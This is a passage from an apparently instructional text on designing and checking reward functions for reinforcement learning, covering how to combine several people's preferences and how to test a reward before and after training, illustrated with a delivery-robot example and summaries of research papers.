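The mean rate is 4.5, which selects D, although two of the three people prefer B to D. The argument for using the mean is that it maximises total value, measured in deliveries. The person with k = 12 gains 32 from having D instead of B, while the other two lose 14 and 12. Adding these figures assumes that a delivery is worth the same to all three. If we assume instead that a near miss is equally bad for all three, we average the value of a delivery in near misses (2, 1 and 0.08), which gives k = 0.97 and selects B. We cannot tell from the three exchange rates which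 assumption is right.

Using the mean also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If the most cautious person's true rate were 6, the mean would be 2.5 and the robot would run B. By claiming 12, that person gets D, which they prefer. The median rate is 1 in either case, so using it leads to B. Garg and colleagues prove that their method, in which people take turns adjusting a shared solution, ends at the median on each dimension if each person's utility is a sum of separate terms for the dimensions. The drawback is that the median doesn't reflect how strongly people hold their preferences, so the result would be the same if the most cautious person had k = 1,200.

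### What pooled comparisons compute

Most preference learning pools everyone's comparisons and fits one Bradley-Terry model, so it does not estimate individual exchange rates. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that the fitted model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, evenly sampled pairs and a model that can give each option any score.

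If our three people compare every pair of the robot's five policies without mistakes, each policy appears in 12 comparisons. B wins 9, A wins 7, C and E win 5 each, and D wins 4. D comes last despite having the highest total utility in the table above, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps poorer students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out, which greatly harms the few who need it. They prove that no algorithm can always recover average utilities from such comparisons, however much data it has. In the robot example, people with k = 6 and k = 12 rank the five policies identically, so their answers are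 the same, but the mean rate selects B in one case and D in the other.

The Borda count's winner also depends on which other policies are in the data. Suppose the data also included six slightly worse versions of D, with about 28 deliveries and 2 near misses each. Everyone prefers D to them, but the person with k = 12 prefers them to B. D would then win 22 comparisons to B's 21 and come first, although nobody's preferences have changed. People can also change the winner by lying. In the original set of five, the person with k = 0.5 can make A win by claiming that B is the worst policy.

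Their method learns a range of scores for each option, and a wide range is a sign of disagreement. They tested it on a public dataset in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both kinds preferred the harmful reply for 25.1% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. In one version of their method, ranking replies by the bottom of their range reduced this to 13.4%. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model.

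### Overruling everyone

If the reward has to be a weighted sum, pooling can even contradict a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this for the Bradley-Terry model and a wide class of similar methods. Here is a case with the same three people and four new policies:

| Policy | Deliveries per day | Near misses per day |
|---|---|---|
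| P | 30 | 3 |
| Q | 30 | 2.9 |
| R | 40 | 4 |
| S | 44 | 7 |

Everyone prefers Q to P. On the other five pairs, the people with k = 0.5 and k = 1 prefer the policy with more deliveries, and the person with k = 12 prefers the other policy. Fitting a weighted sum to equal numbers of answers about every pair gives a reward of about +0.052 per delivery and +0.033 per near miss. The fitted reward therefore increases with each near miss, although all three people dislike them, and it scores P higher than Q.

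This happens because the votes for S over R and for R over P are both two to one, so fitting the model pushes the two leads in reward toward the same size. But S has only 4 more deliveries than R, while R has 10 more than P. S also has 3 more near misses than R, so rewarding near misses makes up some of the shortfall. The unanimous vote for Q hardly counters this, because Q and P differ by only a tenth of a near miss.

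A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that the failure can still occur with polynomials of any fixed degree and with small neural networks. They also show that, under suitable assumptions, weighted sums do respect unanimity if the comparisons are spread evenly over all directions and the two options differ by the same amount in every comparison. Real datasets won't be this uniform, but a team could bring its own closer by choosing or reweighting the pairs.

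Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that ranks options by how many others they beat in majority votes, as far as this is possible with a reward that is a weighted sum and respects unanimous preferences. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalise the reward for every unanimous or majority preference it violates. On real data with several annotators, their reward had 16.12% fewer violations than an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit, so most of them remained.

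For the robot, recording who gave each answer is an easier solution. Each person's answers rank Q above P, so three rewards fitted separately, one per person, would also rank Q above P, as would any sum of them with positive weights.

### Choosing separately or together

Once the team has separate rates, it may not need to combine them. If the three people run robots in different towns, each can choose a policy from the Pareto front. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning: A Tool for Pluralistic Alignment* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) argues for keeping objectives separate in large part for this reason. Pluralistic alignment means building AI for people whose values differ. The paper describes an agent that watches how a person reacts, apologises if the person is displeased, and switches to another of its trained policies to fit its revised estimate of their preferences. For very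 large models, where training a whole set of policies may be impractical, the paper points to a method that trains one copy of the model per objective and blends the copies' internal parameters to suit the user.

People who share a pavement can't each have their own robot policy. They could vote on the finished policies, in which case B would beat each of the others by two to one. Or the team could choose a formula that protects whoever does worst. Vamplew and colleagues discuss the generalised Gini function, which gives the most weight to the person with the lowest utility, and Nash welfare, which multiplies the utilities. Changing the units of one person's utility does not affect which policy has the highest product, so with Nash welfare the team doesn't have to decide whose deliveries are worth more.

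It still needs a zero point for each person, which in bargaining is the utility they get if the talks fail. If the robot would then stay in the depot, all three get a utility of zero. The person with k = 12 would rather have no robot than B, and D is the only one of the four policies that makes everyone better off. If the company would instead carry on with A, the person with k = 0.5 already has their favourite and will refuse any change. So the same people with the same exchange rates end up with D or A, depending on what happens if the talks fail.

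Multi-objective methods can lay out these choices, but people still have to make them. Vamplew and colleagues also note that most of the algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, usually two to four, whereas one well-known theory of human values lists ten. Giving each person their own objective quickly becomes unmanageable. It is much easier to keep the robot's two objectives and collect a thousand values of k, because the front stays the same however many people the team asks.

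Suitable data is also scarce. Vamplew and colleagues single out PRISM, a dataset that records who gave each rating and how much they care about qualities such as factuality and safety. But it is entirely in English, and its raters are online workers. Vamplew and colleagues knew of no agent that handled both several values and several people's priorities among those values.

The objectives also have to cover everything that any affected person considers relevant. A wheelchair user may care most about whether the robot blocks the dropped kerbs. Neither deliveries nor near misses measure that, so this person could not express that concern by voting, bargaining or choosing any value of k.

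## Checking the reward before and after training

Even after a team has questioned everyone affected, the reward can still differ from what people meant. Someone may have answered carelessly, the code may contain a bug, or an objective may be missing. Tests that need no training take the least effort, so they come first.

### Comparing the reward with fresh judgements

The team collects recorded or simulated runs, asks the operator which run in each pair is better, and checks whether the reward gives that run the higher return. The answers should be new, because a reward fitted to earlier answers will tend to agree with them. The returns should come from the training code, including its discount factor, so that the test also covers mistakes in turning the weights into a reward.

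Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, summarise the comparison in one number, the trajectory alignment coefficient, which later served to score EARS:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. The coefficient is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

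Suppose the operator ranks four recorded days, with the results of policies A to D, in the order B, D, C, A. The reward has k = 5:

| Pair | Operator prefers | Returns under the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | B | 0 and 21 | Agree |
| A and C | C | 0 and 21 | Agree |
| A and D | D | 0 and 25 | Agree |
| B and C | B | 21 and 21 | Tied under the reward |
| B and D | B | 21 and 25 | Disagree |
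| C and D | D | 21 and 25 | Agree |

With P = 4, Q = 1, X = 1 and Y = 0, the coefficient is 3/√30, or 0.55.

The coefficient counts every pair equally, regardless of how important it is. In an example by Muslimani and colleagues, a safe drive has a return of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A policy that crashes one time in ten averages 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while most people would rather stay parked. The reward matches people's preferences on the other five pairs, which gives a coefficient of 0.67. That seems fairly high, but the one disagreement is about whether a 10% chance of crashing is acceptable. The team should read the list of disagreements as well as the score.

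Easy pairs raise the score without testing much. Any reward that counts deliveries as good and near misses as bad will rank B above E, whatever its k. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes an extreme case in which researchers checked that each new reward ranked an expert policy above a random one. The check rejected none of roughly 600 rewards, and they dropped it. For the robot, the informative pairs are those near the exchange rates in dispute, such as B and D.

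The runs should also show different kinds of behaviour, because the test will miss faults in behaviour that none of them contains. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking them from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the grid world with food and water, scores from 12 runs correlated highly with scores from 1,200. Twelve runs make 66 pairs, though, and a score from only a few pairs is much less reliable. If a reward agrees with 80% of all possible judgements, its true score is 0.6, but 15 independent pairs could easily give 0.33 or 0.87. Asking the operator to judge some pairs twice is also worthwhile, since no reward can match both answers if they differ.

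Muslimani and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping doesn't change the score for runs that never end, provided that the two runs in each pair start from the same state or from states drawn from the same distribution. If neither holds, shaping can reverse the ranking of the two runs.

### Whether the score helps designers

In a small study in the 2025 paper, 11 practitioners chose between two ready-made rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the one that trained the better policy 65% of the time without the score and 93% of the time with it. Choosing between finished rewards is easier than writing one, so in a 2026 study at Sony AI, Muslimani and colleagues asked another 11 practitioners to set all eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a task in which a simulated spacecraft should land on a pad.

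One of the researchers played the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips. Participants watched 15 of the pairs, then adjusted the weights until they were satisfied. Everyone could see the return of both clips in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often they landed with at least one leg on the pad:

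| | With the score | Without the score |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 6 | 5 |
| Average landing success | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| Success for each participant's reward | 0, 0.17, 0.60, 0.99, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0.99 |
| Average workload rating | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Average number of adjustments | 44 | 50 |

The group without the score could in principle have counted the agreements themselves, so the benefit came from having the count done for them after every change. People with the score still made 44 adjustments on average, ranging from 5 to 89 per person.

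With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. One participant accounts for the entire average of 0.20. The difference in landing success passed a one-sided significance test with p = 0.042, but a two-sided test would roughly double the p-value, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05. The result is at most encouraging for a tool that takes almost no resources to run.

Muslimani and colleagues also fitted the weights directly instead of by hand, with a smooth version of the coefficient as the training target. Agents trained on these rewards landed on the pad 70% of the time, about as often as agents trained on rewards from participants who had the score. A team that fits weights this way needs a separate set of judgements to check the reward, because a high score on the pairs used for fitting is no longer a test.

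### Why agreement does not guarantee a good policy

In the Lander study, a reward with a coefficient of 0.68 never produced a landing on the pad, while one with 0.62 always did. The robot example shows how this can happen. For the operator who ranks the policies B, D, C, A, a reward with k = 2.5 reverses only C and D, and one with k = 4.1 reverses only B and D. Both have a coefficient of 0.67, but training on the first gives B, the operator's favourite, and training on the second gives D.

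A reward function can match every human preference in the sampled pairs and still be wrong, because the agent searches for whatever behavior earns the highest return, and the sampled runs may not include that behavior. For example, if no recorded day shows a robot dumping all its parcels on one doorstep, comparing those days can't reveal that the function rewards it.

A reward can also rank runs well and still be hard to learn from. One participant gave 1,000 for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. Its coefficient was 0.73, but agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17% of the time, probably because an untrained lander almost never lands safely and so has little to learn from. The coefficient is best at catching gross errors before training, and a good score means only that the reward is worth trying in training.

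### Measuring the distance to a known reward

Several other measures compare two reward functions directly. One, EPIC, removes the effect of potential-based shaping and then measures how closely the two rewards correlate over a sample of steps. A distance of 0 means that they lead to the same best policies. These measures need a true reward for comparison, which the team lacks. The team can still use them to check a conversion, such as whether the training code matches the operator's stated formula (deliveries minus k times near misses), but not to find out whether k is wrong.

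Even when a reference reward is available, a reward closer to it may not produce a better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* measured the EPIC distance between rewards written by language models and each environment's own reward, which served as the reference. The correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 on one group of tasks and +0.08 on another. Repeated revision improved the trained policies but mostly did not bring the rewards closer to the reference.

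### Varying the weights

Elicitation usually leaves a range of plausible weights. Sensitivity analysis varies the weights within that range and checks whether the chosen policy changes. If the interviews put the robot operator's k between 3.2 and 3.8, B is best throughout that range, so the team can stop asking questions.

When several exchange rates are uncertain, the team tests every combination of their lowest and highest values, or eight combinations for three rates. A policy that is best in all eight is also best for every value in between, because the weights under which one policy beats another all lie on one side of a flat boundary.

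The analysis should also allow for errors in the measured returns, which shift the thresholds. It has to use the reward as the agent receives it. With the 30-step trips and discount factor of 0.99 described earlier, a k of 3.2 to 3.8 has the same effect as a k of 4.3 to 5.1. Training then gives D at both ends of that range, so the result looks stable even though the operator wants B.

When the policy does change, the worst-case regret shows whether the change matters. If k lies between 3.5 and 4.5, choosing wrongly between B and D loses at most the utility of two deliveries a day. If the range were 2 to 6, the loss could reach eight deliveries a day, and it would be worth asking the operator to choose between B and D directly.

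A team with no existing set of policies to look up has to train policies at the ends of the range of weights, and chance differences between training runs can look like an effect of the weights. Repeating one of the runs with the same weights shows how large those differences are. A small difference between the ends also needs careful interpretation, because training sometimes barely responds to a weight, as with the length rewards for language models.

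### Looking at behaviour as well as returns

A trained policy's returns on fresh runs show how it does only on the objectives the team measured. Suppose two versions of B each make 46 deliveries and have 5 near misses, but one waits on dropped kerbs for a gap in the traffic, where it can block wheelchair users. Their return vectors are identical, so comparing them would not reveal this problem.

Mone and colleagues built a version of Deep Sea Treasure to illustrate the problem. The submarine still trades treasure against travel time, but the treasures lie on both sides of its starting point, so neighbouring policies on the Pareto front can head in opposite directions. If the water on the left belongs to a hostile country, the choice between two such policies matters a great deal, but someone who sees only the returns can't tell which way each policy goes.

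Their diagnostic has three steps:

1. Train a set of policies along the front and record 50 runs of each.
2. Use a neural network to turn each run's states and actions into a short list of numbers, so that similar runs get similar numbers. Average these over each policy's runs.
3. Check whether policies with similar returns also have similar behaviour. Two scores, called trustworthiness and continuity, measure how well close neighbours in one respect remain close in the other, with 1 meaning perfectly. A graph of the distances between neighbouring policies then picks out pairs with similar returns and very different behaviour, and people watch those pairs.

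The results were:

| Task | Policies | Trustworthiness | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine, treasures on both sides | A few | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Submarine, treasures along one slope | A few | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hopping robot (Hopper) | 160 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Odd pairs still occurred despite high overall scores. For the hopping robot, two neighbouring policies selected using the graph looked clearly different on video. One lunged forward with large movements, while the other stayed upright and moved smoothly. The pair selected for the running robot differed too subtly to see immediately.

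The method finds candidates for inspection, but people have to decide whether a difference matters. Its results also depend on the network. On the one-slope task, neighbouring policies should all have been equally far apart in behaviour, but the measured distances ranged from 0.2 to 0.55. The method compares policies with one another, so it can't detect a fault they all share, such as every policy on the robot's front waiting on dropped kerbs.

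People can catch a shared fault by watching the policies, including those with the best scores. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the October 2026 paper that introduced the benchmark BIRD, two of the authors rated 257 clips of trained policies on whether the robot completed its task and, for most clips, whether it did so naturally. The simulated humanoids, which were supposed to walk or crawl, did worst, and even the nine high-scoring policies mentioned earlier looked unnatural. To find out whether training was to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much reward, so the reward was at fault.

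Two raters who knew the purpose of the study provide only weak evidence for general claims, though obvious failures, such as flailing instead of walking, are easy to recognize. Judging by watching was also less reliable in some cases. The raters' rankings correlated at 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness. Their completion ratings followed the benchmark scores closely for simple robot-arm tasks (0.78) but weakly for care robots (0.36), partly because video does not show how hard a robot is pressing on someone's arm. Checking a robot's behavior therefore requires sensors to measure contact force as well as people to judge clumsiness.

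A vision-language model can watch thousands of clips, but the one that judged the clips here was least accurate on policies with high benchmark scores, which are the ones a team is most likely to deploy. On those policies, its ratings were off by about 0.42 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

### Choosing which runs to show

The runs people watch strongly affect how they judge whether a correction helped. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had participants correct an agent that collected coloured balls in a grid world. After each correction, the system proposed a new policy, which participants in three of the four groups could accept or reject. One of these groups saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected, and another saw them on a board where the two policies' scores differed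 most.

The analysis covered 280 people. When the new policy was worse overall, people chose correctly 73% of the time with the contrasting board and 42% of the time with the familiar one. Yet those who saw the familiar board rated the demonstration higher for showing the effect of their feedback. Similarly, an operator who complains about a robot's behavior at one street corner, and then sees it behave perfectly there, may approve a policy that is worse everywhere else.

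Solomon and colleagues used a scoring rule they had also given the participants to pick the contrasting board. A team that doubts its reward has no such rule, but it can pick the routes on which the old and new policies differ most in deliveries, near misses or movement. It should also tell the operator how often such routes occur, since the most striking difference may be rare.

### Acting on the doubt that remains

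No set of tests covers every street the robot will ever see. An older proposal deals with this by changing what the agent does with its reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Their assumption is that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the environments they have in mind:

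chance of writing a reward ∝ exp(β × true return of the behaviour it produces there)

The true return measures how well the behaviour satisfies what the designer actually wants, and β measures how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward, given the written reward.

In their example, a designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. The test area has no lava, so the designer leaves lava out of the reward, and a robot that maximises that reward will drive straight through any lava it meets later. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the test area, so the written reward is no evidence against such a penalty. A cautious robot gives weight to the bad possibilities and goes around the lava. In another version, two sensors always agree during testing but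 disagree afterwards, and the cautious robot heads for the target that both sensors recognise.

The delivery robot example shows how little a successful test establishes. If an engineer set k = 3 because it produced B, any value between 0.8 and 4 would have produced B too. In a town with other thresholds, those values may lead to different policies. If the first town had no cyclists on its pavements, the test gives no information about how much a near miss with a cyclist should count.

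The assumption suits rewards that somebody tuned by watching the results. If k comes from careful interviews, the answers are better evidence, and the team should keep the range they support instead of widening it to span 0.8 to 4. Too much caution is also a problem, because a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar delivers few parcels. Caution helps only if the new situation looks different in the robot's measurements. If dropped kerbs leave no trace in its sensor data, the robot cannot tell that they are unfamiliar.

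A system that is uncertain about the reward can ask the designer again instead of acting cautiously. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) builds on the 2017 model but uses the uncertainty to choose the next test. The system searches many simulated environments for the one where the designer's revised reward would reveal the most about the true weights. The designer looks at the behaviour there and changes the reward, and the search starts again. For the robot, a useful environment would be a street layout where k = 2 and k = 3.5 lead to different behaviour.

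He and Dragan tried this with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. In held-out test environments, rewards designed with the proposed environments led to fewer violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, than rewards designed with random environments or with crowded ones that looked difficult. Some of the most useful cases were nearly empty roads, and in others the car narrowly missed an obstacle without breaking any of the predefined rules. The method has to plan a route for every candidate set of weights in every candidate environment, so 100 of each would mean 10,000 planning problems per question. That is feasible for a simple simulated car, but not if solving each one requires a new reinforcement learning run.

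### Which step to return to

A failed test is most useful if it tells the team what to repair. The same symptom can have several causes, so the following table gives the one to check first:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Step to return to |
|---|---|---|
| The reward ranks a run higher that is worse on every objective | Wrong sign, or an event counted wrongly | Building the reward |
| The stated formula agrees with fresh judgements but the training reward does not | Units, discounting or shaping changed the exchange rate | Building the reward |
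| Both disagree with fresh judgements on close trade-offs | The elicited weight is off | Questioning people, with a different method |
| The operator's answers are consistent but fit no set of weights | The operator has a limit or a priority, or judges something nobody measured | Choosing how objectives combine, then the list of objectives |
| The chosen policy changes within the plausible range of weights, and the possible loss is large | Too little is known about one threshold | Questioning people about that threshold |
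| Another known policy scores higher on the training reward | Training failed | Training, with the weights unchanged |
| The policy scores well and people dislike what they see | An objective is missing, or the agent games a measure | Choosing objectives and measures |
| Policies with nearly equal returns behave very differently | The objectives may leave out something people care about | Showing people both, then the list of objectives |
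| Some people approve of the policy and others reject it | They have different exchange rates | Questioning people separately, then deciding whose rates count |
| The policy works in tests and fails somewhere new | The tests never showed what the reward implies there | Asking again, with the new situation as the example |
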